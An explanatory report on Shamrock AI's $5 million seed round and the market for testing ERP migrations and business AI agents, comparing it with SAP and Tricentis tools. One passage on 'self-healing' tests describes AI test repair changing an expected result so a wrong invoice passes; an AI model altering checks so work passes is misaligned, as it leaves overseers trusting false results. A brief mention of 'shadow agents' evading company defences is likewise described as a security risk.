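# Shamrock AI's $5 million seed round and the case for independent checks on business AI agents

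## The funding round and the company

Shamrock AI is a start-up based in Shillong, the capital of the Indian state of Meghalaya. It sells software that large companies use to test their business systems and the AI agents that have begun to work inside them. In October 2026 it raised $5 million from two venture capital firms, Endiya Partners and Capria Ventures. Business Standard's *Shamrock AI raises $5 million in seed round led by Endiya Partners* (2026) reported the round on 15 October and included an interview with Anuraag Nallapati, one of the three founders.

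The round is small for an AI company in 2026, but it is worth examining because it rests on the assumption that large companies will pay an outsider to check AI agents before those agents handle orders, payments and accounts. Business software vendors and auditors could also do this work. The vendors already offer their own testing tools, and auditors have long checked company records.

### Business systems and AI agents

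Most large companies use an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that records and manages their orders, stock, purchases, payroll and accounts. When a bicycle maker sells ten bicycles to a shop, for example, a clerk enters the order once. The system then lowers the stock count, adds the delivery to the warehouse's list, produces the invoice and books the sale in the accounts. This saves a lot of typing, but one wrong setting, such as a tax rate, carries through to every invoice and accounting entry that depends on it.

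An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task over several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. CIO&Leader's *How SAP Is Building AI Agents That Think and Act* gives an everyday example from the ERP systems of SAP, the German company whose software many of the world's largest firms use. When a supplier's invoice arrives, the agent compares it with the purchase order, which records what the buyer ordered, and the goods receipt, which records what the warehouse received. If the three agree, the agent posts the invoice for payment. If they don't, it passes the invoice to a person.

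People therefore see only the exceptions. This saves them from reading thousands of correct invoices, but it is also the reason to check the agent itself. When an agent overlooks a discrepancy, it passes on no exception, and the company pays a wrong bill that no employee has looked at. The same CIO&Leader interview describes a later stage in which a sales agent hands an order to a logistics agent, which then works with a finance agent on the billing. A mistake at the start of such a chain could reach the customer's bill before anyone notices.

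A migration is the move of a company's data, settings and processes from one ERP system to another. If the old system lets a supplier's invoices wait 30 days for payment, the new one must too, and a large company has a very long list of such details. Many of SAP's customers are now migrating from its older system, ECC, to the current one, S/4HANA. SAP's standard support for ECC ends in 2027. *SAP Sapphire 2026 highlights* (Stokes, 2026), an account of SAP's yearly conference published by the testing company Tricentis, reports that customers were still feeling pressure from the deadline this spring. Tricentis sells testing tools for these migrations, so it benefits when customers feel that urgency, but SAP set the date.

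Assurance means evidence, gathered by testing or review, that a system does what the people who rely on it need. Suppose a company is about to move its payroll to a new system. It can run last month's pay through both systems and compare the payslips. If all 4,000 match, the finance director has a reason to go ahead that doesn't depend on the seller's word. If ten don't match, someone has to explain why. But if nobody took parental leave last month, even a perfect match doesn't show how the new system pays people on parental leave.

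### The round

A seed round is an early sale of shares in a start-up, usually before the company has steady revenue. If the company fails, the investors normally lose their money. Shamrock AI's seed round was also its first institutional round, meaning the first time professional funds had invested in it.

Seed rounds vary a lot in size. Five million dollars is ordinary for a start-up of this kind, perhaps slightly low for one that sells to very large companies. On the day of the Shamrock AI news, VCCircle's *Shamrock AI, AdGraam, Formial Labs, three others bag early-stage cheques* (2026) also listed seed rounds of about $320,000 for AdGraam, which makes AI tools for advertising, and $6.6 million for Parallel Loop, which sells AI services to medium-sized and large companies. HelmGuard, a British start-up whose AI agents automate risk and compliance checks, is closer to Shamrock AI's line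 of work. SecurityWeek reported that it raised $7.3 million in seed funding.

A seed round funds a company while it works toward a larger round, which can come quickly. Geordie AI, a London start-up that sells security and governance software for AI agents, announced a seed round of $6.5 million in September 2025. Less than a year later, Fortune (2026) reported, it raised $30 million in a Series A, the round that usually follows the seed. Fortune calculated from filings with the British company register that Geordie was worth about $180 million, including the new money. If all of the $30 million went into new shares, the investors in that round got about a sixth of the company. Geordie is only one success, so it doesn't show how many seed-funded companies never reach a second round.

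Shamrock AI's round was led by Endiya Partners, a Hyderabad venture capital firm that backs young Indian technology companies, many of them in business software, healthcare and hardware such as chips. A lead investor normally settles the terms and puts in the largest share. Capria Ventures, which also invested, is based in Seattle and backs start-ups in India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. In recent years it has emphasized companies that apply generative AI. A business-software company with engineers in India and customers in America suits both firms. How they split the $5 million is not public.

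Anvesh Ramineni, a partner at Endiya, explained the investment to Business Standard by saying that companies are adopting AI quickly, but the hard part is still making it "accountable and independently validated" in critical business settings. The key word is "independently". An investor's statement about a company it has just bought into is weak evidence that customers agree, but it shows what Endiya thinks it paid for.

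Nallapati told the newspaper that the money would go first to hiring and "maturing the product", and then to sales and marketing. Putting the product ahead of sales suggests that the founders regard it as unfinished, even though Shamrock AI already reports very large customers. That would be normal for a company in its first year.

### The company

Sarat Addanki, Michael (Mick) Gallagher and Anuraag Nallapati founded Shamrock AI in 2026, so the company was less than ten months old when it announced the round. Nallapati is head of product and strategy. The coverage of the round gives no titles for Addanki and Gallagher and does not describe what any of the three did before. This makes the company harder to judge, because a firm this young has almost no record of its own. A buyer or investor would ordinarily look instead at whether the founders had, for example, run large ERP projects or built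 testing software.

Besides the headquarters in Shillong, the company has offices in Hyderabad and San Francisco. Nallapati expects 70 to 80 per cent of the staff to work in India, where the company will develop the core product, while the teams that deal with customers will be based in the United States. Many Indian business-software companies divide their work this way because engineers cost less in India and the largest customers are often American.

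Shillong is a less usual location, since most Indian technology companies settle in Bengaluru, Hyderabad or around Delhi. The government of Meghalaya would like to change that. On 17 November 2026 the state's chief minister, Conrad Sangma, opened a job fair in Shillong with 125 AI jobs on offer and spoke of making Meghalaya a centre for the industry. IANS's *Meghalaya eyes 'India's next AI Valley' tag* (2026) reported that Shamrock AI's chief executive, whom it did not name, came from San Francisco with the founders as guests of honour. The company advertised six types of job, all open to people with no work experience, including an engineer for AI agents, an analyst for automation in SAP S/4HANA and an analyst for "AI quality and validation". The two analyst posts suggest that people will do some of the checking alongside the software, although the titles alone don't show how much.

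Straight after its sentences about Shamrock AI, the same IANS article mentions a "firm" with more than 1,000 employees worldwide that plans to open a global capability centre in Meghalaya, which is an office where a multinational does its own technical or administrative work. That size is hard to believe of Shamrock AI, since its whole seed round would come to $5,000 each for 1,000 employees. Several companies took part in the fair, and the "firm" may well be another of them. It would be a mistake to use the figure as a count of Shamrock AI's staff, for which no reliable figure has appeared.

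Shamrock AI says it has several customers in the Fortune 500, a yearly list of the 500 largest American companies by revenue, but does not name them. Two of them, a maker of AI hardware and a healthcare company, rank in the top 100. Shamrock AI plans to look for more customers in high-tech manufacturing, retail, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, oil and gas, banking and finance, and fashion, starting with the largest companies in each, and wants about 15 customers by the end of 2027.

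Having several customers of that size is striking for a company founded the same year, because large companies tend to buy slowly, especially when software touches their accounts. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as the founders having relationships from earlier work or some customers running a paid trial in one department. "Customer" can mean either a trial like that or a contract for the whole company, and nothing published so far distinguishes the two.

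### Two meanings of agentic testing

Shamrock AI calls what it sells "agentic assurance". The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as the more common "agentic testing", which people use to mean both testing AI agents and having AI agents test other software. Computer Weekly's *Tricentis delivers agentic AI Testing for SAP Business Transformation* distinguishes the two meanings of "agentic testing".

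To check whether the agent that handles invoices does its job properly, a tester could prepare several hundred invoices, plant errors in some of them (a wrong quantity, a duplicate, a price that differs from the order), and count how many of the faulty ones the agent approves for payment. The tester would also count the correct invoices it held back, because an agent that sent every invoice to a person would approve no faulty ones but would save no work.

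Using AI agents to test other software is a different job, and a company can have it done even if it uses no AI agents in its own operations. Tricentis, for example, lets a user describe a business process in ordinary language and then builds the test from the description. Its marketing head, Ryan Yackel, told Computer Weekly that testers previously had to scan the application, collect its elements and edit the steps before any automatic test could run. Microsoft has used AI this way on its own systems. The team that runs its commerce and financial platforms faced a fixed deadline for an SAP migration and cut its regression testing from three days to one hour. Regression testing repeats old tests after a change to see whether the change broke anything. Microsoft's figure measures speed and doesn't show how many errors the tests miss.

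Shamrock AI's description of itself covers both using AI to test other software and testing AI agents. The fullest version is in *Shamrock AI Raises $5 Million in Seed Funding Led by Endiya Partners* (2026), an item on Bipsiq, a website that collects funding news. According to the item, the software uses a map of a company's processes, systems, data and settings to give AI agents the background they need for testing. Its first use is to automate testing and validation during large ERP changes, particularly S/4HANA migrations, which is a case of AI testing other software. The item also describes the technology as a way to make AI agents more reliable when they work in ERP systems, which is closer to testing the agents.

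Shamrock AI seems further along in checking systems and data than in checking agents. Nallapati explained the company to Business Standard in terms of trust in agents, saying that the experts who know a process have to believe an agent will perform as expected before they let it run. Yet Bipsiq describes the work for existing customers as data validation and "business process assurance", neither of which requires the customer to have agents in operation. If that description is accurate, the company currently earns its money mostly from checking systems and data, and checking agents is more of a plan.

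Demand for migration testing already exists, and SAP's deadline supports it, but it should shrink as companies finish moving. Demand for checks on agents depends on how many agents companies use and whether they want an outsider to check them. A start-up could support itself with migration testing while it waits for demand for agent checks to grow, provided the two products have enough in common.

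Shamrock AI is not the only company using the phrase "agentic assurance". On 22 October, a week after the news of its round, the Bengaluru company CRMIT Solutions launched an "Agentic Assurance Model", a five-layer framework for judging whether AI agents are ready for real business processes. Business Standard's *CRMIT Introduces Agentic Assurance Model to Help Enterprises Build Trust* (2026) is a paid press release, so it is evidence of little beyond what CRMIT wants to sell. CRMIT uses the phrase for checks on agents, which is only half of what Shamrock AI means by it. A buyer comparing the two would have to ask each company exactly what it tests.

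### Undisclosed figures and conflicting reports

The accounts of the round agree on the amount and the investors but differ on where the company will sell. Nallapati told Business Standard that the company would prioritize the United States, then Europe, then Asia-Pacific. VCCircle and Bipsiq both reported a plan to expand in the Middle East, which was not on that list. The company may have a particular opportunity there, or its plans may still be loose. A fourth region would be a lot to take on for a company that has raised one small round.

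The three accounts' agreement on everything else is weak evidence that those details are accurate. All three describe the use of the money in nearly the same words, which suggests that they drew on the same company announcement. Only the Business Standard article adds an interview, with a founder. Everything known about the customers and the product therefore comes from Shamrock AI, and no customer has publicly confirmed any of it.

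Shamrock AI has not disclosed its valuation in the round or the size of the investors' stake. Start-ups often keep both private at this stage, and Fortune had to work out Geordie's valuation from official filings. Shamrock AI has not disclosed its revenue or exact number of customers either, so it is unclear whether it has three large contracts or a handful of small trials. The company has not named its customers, though large companies often forbid suppliers to name them.

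The more serious omission is any measured result of the product. Shamrock AI could publish one without naming a customer or disclosing its finances. For instance, it could report how many of the known errors in a test migration its software found, how many false alarms the software raised, and how experienced human testers did on the same material.

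## The case for an outside company that checks

Shamrock AI has no measured result to cite, so it relies on Nallapati's argument about the trust of process experts. Nallapati told Business Standard that this trust matters especially when agents support billions of dollars in revenue.

The experts' caution is reasonable. For example, the head of billing at a large manufacturer might have to decide whether an agent may send invoices alone. Few people will notice if it sends 20,000 correct invoices, but 300 wrong ones will bring calls from 300 customers. A demonstration on sample invoices shows little about how the agent will handle this manufacturer's own special prices and odd tax cases, so the safe choice is to keep approving every invoice by hand, even though the agent then saves almost no work. A good test on the manufacturer's own cases could change that decision, and Shamrock AI wants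 to sell such a test.

Companies with no stake in Shamrock AI accept part of this. The chip company NVIDIA, describing its work with SAP, writes that an agent that can change company records without review at every step needs boundaries, enforced policies and an audit trail before it does real work. NVIDIA gains when companies use more agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as solvable. These safeguards also do more to control what an agent does than to check whether its work is correct. An agent with permission to send invoices can stay within its boundaries, leave a complete audit trail and still send a wrong invoice.

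Ramineni's phrase "independently validated" implies that an outsider should do the testing. One reason is money, since the firm that installs a system usually wants to finish on time, and each fault it finds in its own work causes a delay. Even honest installers who misunderstand a pricing rule will probably write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, and the system will pass it. An outsider who goes back to the original contract might notice the mistake.

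Large companies also rarely use software from only one maker. An order may start on a sales website, pass through the ERP system and end in a warehouse program from a third company. Each maker knows its own part best, but faults often arise where data passes from one part to the next. An outside company can check the whole route without having its own product on it.

An outside checker also has drawbacks. It has to read prices, contracts and perhaps payroll, so one more supplier has access to the company's most sensitive records. It also starts out knowing less about the business than the people who run it. And because the customer chooses and pays the checker, being a separate company doesn't automatically make it independent. Auditors have much older rules for this problem than software companies do.

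### Why Shamrock AI starts with SAP migrations

Shamrock talks mainly about agents, but starting with S/4HANA migrations makes commercial sense. A migrating customer has to test most of its business anyway, has already set aside a budget, and still has the old system to compare with the new one. It also makes technical sense, because any agents the customer uses later will act on the data and rules the migration leaves in place.

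Moving from ECC to S/4HANA requires someone to translate old rules into new ones, and a bad translation often produces no error message. For example, ECC kept customers and suppliers as separate kinds of record, while S/4HANA combines them into one kind, the "business partner". A firm that both buys from the company and sells to it may therefore have two records before the move and one after. ECC also spread financial accounting and internal cost accounting over several sets of tables, which S/4HANA combines in a single journal. Customer rebates, which a seller pays back to a customer who has bought enough over the year, run on a different component in the new system.

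Companies tend to reorganize when they switch software. Zimmer Biomet, an American maker of artificial joints and other medical devices, told its customers that S/4HANA would give it more common processes and data, and that the sales activity of one of its legal entities would merge into another. After a move like that, a correct invoice can look different from last month's because the seller's legal name has changed. A simple comparison of old and new will show both intended changes and mistakes, and a tester has to tell them apart.

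SAP's support dates push customers to do all this soon. Standard support for older releases of ECC 6.0 ended in 2025. The 2027 deadline, which SAP set in 2020, applies to the latest releases of ECC, and customers can pay extra for support until the end of 2030. SAP has since added an option that runs to 2033 for large customers who commit to its cloud service. An unsupported system keeps working, but its owner can no longer count on SAP for routine security fixes or tax-law updates.

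TechTarget's *SAP unveils agentic AI tools to partially automate ERP suite* (2026) reported from SAP's yearly conference that SAP presented S/4HANA mostly as a way to get the benefits of AI, without the frenzied urgency one might expect so close to the end-of-2027 deadline. The later dates matter more for Shamrock AI than that deadline. A large company that starts migrating now is unlikely to finish in time, so the market for migration testing should last some years beyond 2027.

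Testing's share of the work in a migration is hard to measure. SAP's *AI Assistants for ERP Migration* (2026) lists configuration, data preparation, migration and automated testing, but doesn't give the share of the work that each takes. Any single percentage would be misleading because testing also happens during the other stages. For example, a team has to check its prepared customer records before loading them and again afterwards.

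Microsoft's account of moving its Global Trade Services system to S/4HANA gives a better idea of the load. The team rehearsed the whole move three times. The cutover from the old system to the new took 144 hours in the first rehearsal, 36 in the second, 11 in the third and six in the real move. Before automation, the weekly regression tests took three days, more than half of each working week.

ERP News, announcing a new product from the testing company Panaya, calls testing a "major bottleneck" in S/4HANA projects and blames scattered knowledge, shrinking expertise and slow manual work. Panaya sells testing products, so this claim should be discounted somewhat, but it fits well with Microsoft's three days a week. Microsoft's story is also a mild warning for Shamrock AI, because Microsoft used a migration tool it had built in-house. Other Fortune 500 companies with strong engineers may do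 the same, though most don't have Microsoft's engineers.

### An example: the lost discount

An invented example shows why the choice of comparison matters so much. A manufacturer sells bicycle lamps at $50 each. Its contract with one chain of shops grants a discount of 10 per cent, and the old ERP system holds that discount as a rule attached to the customer. The chain orders 100 lamps. The correct invoice is

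100 × $50 × (1 − 0.10) = $4,500.

The manufacturer then migrates to S/4HANA. The price, customer and product records transfer correctly, but the discount rule doesn't. When the chain next orders 100 lamps, the new system multiplies 100 by $50 and invoices $5,000. It also records a $5,000 sale in the ledger and shows that the chain owes $5,000.

A tester who looks only inside the new system will find nothing wrong. The invoice lists the 100 lamps that the warehouse shipped, its price matches the price list, and its total matches the ledger. These records agree because they all come from the same incomplete set of rules. The tester can find the missing $500 only by comparing the invoice with something outside the new system, such as the contract or the old system's invoice for the same order.

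A test oracle is whatever testers use to determine the right result. In a migration, the old system is a convenient oracle because a team can list every difference without reading a contract, as in the payroll comparison. But this method treats the old system's mistakes as correct. If a typing error had caused the old system to give the chain 12 per cent off for years, it would have invoiced $4,400, and the comparison would flag a new system that correctly charged $4,500. The contract is the better oracle here, but it is slower to use because a person or a language model has to find the right clause and interpret it.

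Undercharging is more dangerous than overcharging for a seller that relies on complaints to find its errors. The shop chain will probably complain about paying $500 too much. If it uses an agent to check invoices against purchase orders, the agent will hold this invoice back, and the manufacturer will learn of its mistake when the payment is late. But if the migration had turned the 10 per cent discount into 20 per cent, the invoice would come to $4,000, the manufacturer would lose $500 on every such order, and the customer would have little reason to mention it.

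An AI agent in charge of billing would look up the price in the new system, find no discount, and send an invoice for $5,000. It would get a perfect score on a test of whether it follows the system's data. The head of billing could have excellent evidence that the agent works as designed and still send out wrong invoices, faster than before and with fewer people looking at them. This is probably the best argument for Shamrock AI's combination of products, because checks on an agent are much less useful if nobody has checked the data and settings it uses.

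### How the product is supposed to work

Shamrock AI's product is built around what the company calls an Enterprise Business Knowledge Graph, a network of items and the links between them. The items might include a contract, a customer, a discount rule, a type of invoice and a revenue account. The links might record that the contract sets the discount, the discount lowers the invoice, and the invoice adds to the revenue account.

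The scale of a modern ERP system explains why somebody would want such a map. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, spoke at this year's conference of more than seven million data fields in a customer's ERP landscape, as TechTarget reported. No tester can keep track of how they all affect one another. (SAP has a knowledge graph of its own for the same reason.)

A program can follow the links in either direction. It can move forward from a setting that someone has just changed and list everything the change might affect, so that the team reruns 60 relevant tests instead of all 6,000. It can also move backward from a wrong figure to the data and rules that produced it. Neo4j publicizes a talk about a data product built this way, in which the developers found that both jobs, impact analysis and lineage traversal, fit naturally into a graph. Neo4j sells graph databases, so it has a reason to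 promote the talk, but the claim is fairly uncontroversial because both jobs consist of following connections.

In the lamp example, the program could start at the $5,000 invoice and trace it back through the price calculation to the customer's contract, where the discount appears. That works only if the graph includes the contract or the old system's rules. If Shamrock AI built the graph from the new system alone, the discount would be missing from the graph too, and the AI agents doing the testing would have no reason to look for it. A graph can also contain false links or go out of date when someone changes a setting. Experiments are needed to find out whether graphs like this make AI more accurate in practice.

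According to Bipsiq, AI agents use the graph for automated testing, data validation and integration checks. Automated testing means running a business process, such as entering an order, and checking the result. Data validation means checking that records are complete and correct, for instance that all 40,000 customer records arrived with the right payment terms. Integration checks cover the points where systems exchange data. If the ERP system orders 100 lamps from the warehouse and the warehouse program reads this as 100 boxes of lamps, the shop chain receives too many lamps, even though each system may be working properly on its own.

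The Bipsiq item is the only published account with any detail about the design. No manual, technical paper or public demonstration from Shamrock AI has been found. The table below lists the steps such a system would need and separates those Bipsiq describes from those inferred from the task.

| Step | In the lamp example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records and settings of the systems | Collect prices, customers and discount rules from ECC and S/4HANA | Inferred |
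| Link processes, systems, data and settings in a graph | Connect the contract, discount, invoice and ledger | Described |
| Choose what to test | Pick customers who have special prices | Inferred |
| Establish the right result | Take $4,500 from the contract or the old system | Inferred |
| Run the test | Enter an order for 100 lamps in the new system | Described |
| Check data and connections between systems | Compare the order, delivery, invoice and ledger | Described |
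| Flag inconsistencies | Report a difference of $500 | Described |
| Rule out intended changes and find the cause | Confirm that the contract still applies and trace the missing rule | Inferred |
| Send the fault to someone who can correct it, then test again | Restore the discount and rerun the order | Inferred |

The inferred steps are ordinary for this type of software. *AI-Driven Testing for SAP HANA*, Govindaraj's summary of a conference session, describes a similar approach in which AI agents derive tests from the written requirements and the system's metadata (its own descriptions of its tables and fields), run them, shift testing toward the areas with the most risk or change, and analyse the defects they find. Shamrock AI may well do something similar, but a resemblance to other products doesn't prove it.

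Above all, a buyer should ask how the product determines which result is correct. Running tests and spotting that two numbers differ are comparatively easy to automate, but deciding which number is correct may require knowledge that exists only in a contract, an old email or the memory of someone in sales. The software will save less labour than a buyer might hope if it refers every doubtful case to a person, but it needs a good record of accuracy if it resolves those cases without one.

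The "self-healing" tests that Computer Weekly lists among the Tricentis tools' features raise the same issue. They reduce the work of maintaining tests, which is very useful when a button has moved and the test only has to find it again. It would be harmful if the repair extended to the expected result, because a test that changed its expected answer from $4,500 to $5,000 would then pass. Any company that lets AI write or repair its tests needs to keep the right answers somewhere the AI can't edit them.

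### A migration that ended in court

Zimmer Biomet's $172 million lawsuit against Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting and accounting firms, shows how much money a disputed migration can involve. Zimmer Biomet hired Deloitte to install S/4HANA. UpperEdge's *Deloitte’s Defense Unfolds*, an analysis of the court filings, says the plan was to merge nine older ERP systems into one across North and Latin America, covering finance, supply chain, manufacturing and order handling. The parties signed the work order in 2021 and planned the first North American deployments for late 2022. The system went live in July 2024, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Zimmer Biomet sues Deloitte for $172M*.

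Zimmer Biomet sued Deloitte in New York on 4 September 2025. Its lawyers, Loeb & Loeb (2025), say Deloitte promised skills and tools it didn't have, staffed the project with inexperienced people, and delivered a system "riddled with defects and functionality gaps". The claims include fraud and breach of contract. In Becker's account, Zimmer Biomet also alleges that Deloitte "concealed system defects" before the launch and that these defects then caused "massive disruptions" to its operations and supply chain.

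Zimmer Biomet wants at least $172 million. Becker's Spine Review's *Deloitte asks court to throw out $172M Zimmer lawsuit* breaks this down into $94 million in fees, $15 million that Deloitte invoiced while trying to fix the errors, and $72 million in other costs after the launch. These add up to $181 million, so some may overlap. UpperEdge puts the fees in the original work order at $63 million, and later additions to the project might explain why the $94 million is higher.

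Deloitte asked the court on 7 November 2025 to dismiss the case. It argues that Zimmer Biomet never gave proper notice of a breach, and that a private contract between two companies falls outside a law about conduct toward consumers. UpperEdge reads the filing as not denying that the project had difficulties. Deloitte's defence is that the process followed the contract, with Zimmer Biomet approving each phase and raising no objection within the time allowed. Coverage ends with this motion, so Zimmer Biomet's account of the defects remains an allegation.

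If the allegation about concealed defects is true, the case directly supports Ramineni's point about independence, because Zimmer Biomet would have depended on the installer to learn whether the installer's own work was sound. An outside company that ran a few thousand old orders through the new system before July 2024 might have found the faults in time for Zimmer Biomet to postpone the launch.

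An outside check also looks cheap compared with the possible losses. Shamrock AI's contracts start at around $200,000 a year. If a failed migration costs $172 million, a contract at that price pays for itself when it lowers the chance of failure by just over 0.1 percentage points. A $2 million contract, near the upper end of the company's prices, would need to lower the chance by about 1.2 points. This calculation is generous because it applies the damages from one side's lawsuit to other companies' projects, and most troubled migrations surely cost less. But even if the loss were a tenth as large, the $200,000 contract would need to lower the chance by only about 1.2 points.

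But several of the problems in the case have little to do with missing tests. UpperEdge reports that about $50 million of the $63 million fell due on fixed dates whether or not the work met a set standard, and that Deloitte could change its staff without Zimmer Biomet's approval. UpperEdge sells advice on such contracts, so it has reason to blame the contract. It also sells independent oversight of ERP projects by people, so outside checking is already an established trade, and Shamrock AI would compete with consultants as well as software. Still, UpperEdge's point about payment is a good one, because an outside test report on the new system would have given Zimmer Biomet a much stronger position if the contract had let it withhold money until the system passed.

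## The case for checks supplied by SAP and its partners

A company that wants such a test report doesn't have to buy it from a start-up. Deloitte did the disputed work at Zimmer Biomet. SAP wrote S/4HANA but didn't lead the installation, so a testing tool from SAP would have been almost as independent of the installer as one from Shamrock AI. SAP earns money when customers migrate, which gives it some reason to prefer favorable results. But the argument for independence counts against SAP mainly when the work being checked is its own, such as a billing agent it built.

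SAP's main advantage is that it knows its own software. Its engineers designed the tables in which S/4HANA stores orders, invoices and accounts, and they know which programs write to them. An outsider has to work this out from manuals and each customer's system, and redo some of that work when SAP changes the software. Even Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*, an article mostly critical of SAP, accepts that no other vendor connects finance, supply chain, procurement, staffing and production so closely in one system.

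SAP can also put a check at the point where the mistake happens. An outside tester usually finds a wrong invoice after the system has produced it, whereas a check inside the ERP system could stop the invoice before it goes out. The customer also wouldn't have to show its prices or payroll to another supplier. In *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026), Florian Kunzke, SAP's global director of AI strategy, similarly argues that the tools for governing agents should be as close as possible to the applications people use.

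### SAP's Knowledge Graph and agent controls

SAP, which designed the system, has a map of the same general kind as Shamrock AI's, called the Knowledge Graph. It reportedly covers the more than seven million data fields that Klein mentioned in the spring. It gives SAP's AI agents, branded Joule, the meaning of each field and its links to others. An agent reading an invoice can use it to find the order and delivery the invoice belongs to and the ledger entry it should produce.

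In the lamp example, the graph could show a testing agent where S/4HANA keeps customer discounts and which invoices should use them. That would save an outsider a lot of work, but the graph couldn't show that this chain of shops is entitled to a 10 per cent discount.

SAP is trying to bring in that kind of knowledge too. On 27 October 2026, SAP (2026) promised that the graph would take in data from more sources unique to each customer, including non-SAP ones. In May it had presented a feature called company memory, which collects process descriptions, policies, Teams chats and chains of approval emails. If a salesperson once agreed a discount by email, the feature might find it. But *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, reports that SAP could not name a customer using company memory in daily operations when it announced the feature.

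In late October SAP moved much of this from early testing to general release. Its chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, said the whole SAP Business AI Platform, including the Knowledge Graph and the tools for building and managing agents, was now generally available, Tredger reported. That normally means any customer can buy it, whereas before only selected customers could try it. SAP was more careful in its written announcement, which uses the future tense for several of the newest parts, including the customer-specific data in the graph and a gateway for monitoring and auditing a company's AI traffic. A buyer should therefore ask about each feature separately.

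Customers may also be slow to adopt agents after their release. *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026), SAP's own account of the conference, counts 300 agents from SAP and its partners. It also quotes Robert Mueller of Bosch Digital, an early customer SAP chose to put on stage. His teams liked what they had tested but had yet to bring Joule into daily use, which was their next step.

For checking agents, SAP's main product is the AI Agent Hub. The guide that SAP (2026) published for its May conference lists these functions:

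- A registry of the company's agents, including agents from other makers.
- A verification process that records each agent's risk rating and the compliance rules that apply to it.
- Measurements of how often an agent reaches its goal and whether it uses the right tools.
- "Agent mining", which compares the steps an agent took with the steps of the intended process.

The first two were available in May, and SAP planned to release the others between July and September. All four are useful, and a company with 200 agents probably needs the registry first. But the billing agent that sent the shops an invoice for $5,000 could do well on all four, because it reached its goal with the right tools and steps. "Verified" in this product means that the agent has a complete governance record, not that its invoices are correct.

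SAP's Billing Assistant comes closer to addressing the lamp problem. SAP says it detects billing inconsistencies and validates data before an invoice is created. It could catch the missing discount earlier than any outside tester, but only if it also reads the sales contract.

SAP's position is weaker with agents from other companies. The hub can list them, but in May SAP offered the detailed measurements only for SAP agents. Forrester considers it unproven that "verified" status will bring equally strong controls to agents that run on other companies' systems. A manufacturer with a sales agent from Salesforce and a billing agent from SAP would want to put both through the same test, which gives an outside tester a good opportunity.

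### What Tricentis offers through SAP

SAP relies heavily on Tricentis to test business processes. The two companies already sold SAP Enterprise Continuous Testing by Tricentis, and in May 2026 they added the AI that builds a test from a user's description of a process. Yackel, the Tricentis marketing head, told Computer Weekly that deciding what to test and how to structure the test used to take deep knowledge of SAP, but that employees can now just describe their daily work.

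This makes tests cheaper, but the result depends on the description. A clerk who enters lamp orders may never think about the chain's discount, because the old system always applied it automatically. A test built from that clerk's account might confirm that the order produces an invoice without checking that the invoice includes the 10 per cent discount.

The way customers pay may matter as much as the technology. SAP sells the product as a "solution extension", its term for a partner's product that it offers alongside its own. Customers pay for the AI-written tests with SAP AI Units, which are credits for SAP's AI features. A company that already has these credits can start without approving a new supplier, a process that can take months in a large company. Shamrock AI has to go through that process with every new customer.

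The tests also work with tools that many migrating companies already have. Customers can connect their existing SAP Signavio process models to testing through SAP Cloud ALM, a tool for managing SAP projects. Another Tricentis product that SAP sells, Change Impact Analysis, examines program code to find which processes a change affects, so the team can skip unnecessary tests. Shamrock AI's graph should also be able to do that.

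The table compares the two offers, using descriptions from Computer Weekly and SAP for one and coverage of the seed round for the other.

| Point | SAP and Tricentis | Shamrock AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of business knowledge | Signavio process models and analysis of program code | Its own graph of processes, systems, data and settings |
| How a test begins | A user describes the process in ordinary language | AI agents draw on the graph; the user's part is undisclosed |
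| Migration testing | Yes, within SAP's own tools | Yes, as the first use of the product |
| Checking transferred data | Not part of the May launch | Yes, reportedly part of the work for current customers |
| Checking AI agents | SAP measures its own agents; Tricentis also tests agents | Part of the plan, with few details |
| Payment | SAP AI Units | Yearly contract from about $200,000 |
| Experience | Tricentis cites more than 20 years | Founded in 2026 |

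Tricentis looks like the safer purchase for a company that runs mostly on SAP and wants to test ordinary processes. Shamrock AI's best chance is probably in checking transferred data and covering several vendors' systems at once, although Tricentis also has products for non-SAP software. Neither company reported in its announcement how many errors its AI found and missed, so nobody can yet say which tests better.

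Shamrock AI isn't the only outsider either. Panaya has analysed and tested ERP changes for many years, and the Indian technology company Infosys bought it in 2015 for about $200 million. The Texas company Worksoft has long sold automated tests of business processes, many of them for SAP customers. A customer convinced of the need for an outside checker could still choose one of these older firms.

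### SAP's rules for access

An outside tester needs access to an SAP system to check it. Programs usually get access through an API, an interface that lets one program read data from another or send it instructions. A web shop might use one API to place an order in the ERP system and another to check whether it has shipped.

In April 2026 SAP tightened its rules for these interfaces. SAP (2026) set them out in a short document, the SAP API Policy, version v.4.2026a. Three of its rules matter most to a tester:

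- Outside programs may use only published APIs, meaning those that SAP lists in its online catalogue or its product documentation, and only for the purposes documented there. SAP allows some exceptions, for example for interfaces that customers have written themselves in certain installations.
- Nobody may extract or copy data systematically or on a large scale except through services that SAP has approved for it.
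- Generative or partly autonomous AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" may connect only by routes SAP has endorsed.

SAP's policy lets it monitor use and slow down, suspend or end access for anyone who breaks the rules. Users may not use intermediary services, custom code or impersonation to get around them. The policy doesn't limit any legal duty SAP has to let customers export their data.

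SAP gives 27 April as the policy's publication date, but Gartner's *First Take* (2026), published on 24 April, dates the policy to 22 April and says it took effect immediately. SAPinsider still treated the April policy as current in September, and no later version has been found, so v.4.2026a is very probably the one in force in December 2026.

SAP's first reason is stability. In slides for its user groups, SAP reports that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and causes sudden peaks that the older interfaces were not built to handle. According to ASUG, the user group for the Americas, an agent that knows too little about a system often works by trial and error, and each attempt adds calls. With some products, the load grew so sharply that SAP had to slow down certain customers.

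Security is the second reason. SAP warns of "shadow agents" that get past a company's usual defences, and of attacks on the software components used to build AI tools. The concern is fair because an agent with a valid password can do a lot of damage in an accounting system if its plan is mistaken.

The third reason, SAP's know-how, may be the most worrying for Shamrock AI. Klein, SAP's chief executive, said on an earnings call that SAP would not charge customers for access to their own data. But he distinguished this from access to "the domain knowhow sitting in our ERP", which SAP intends to protect, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. That know-how includes the data model and process logic. An SAP-sponsored article in VentureBeat argues that an agent that follows a sales order through delivery and billing to the ledger takes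 in the definitions and relationships that SAP has developed over five decades.

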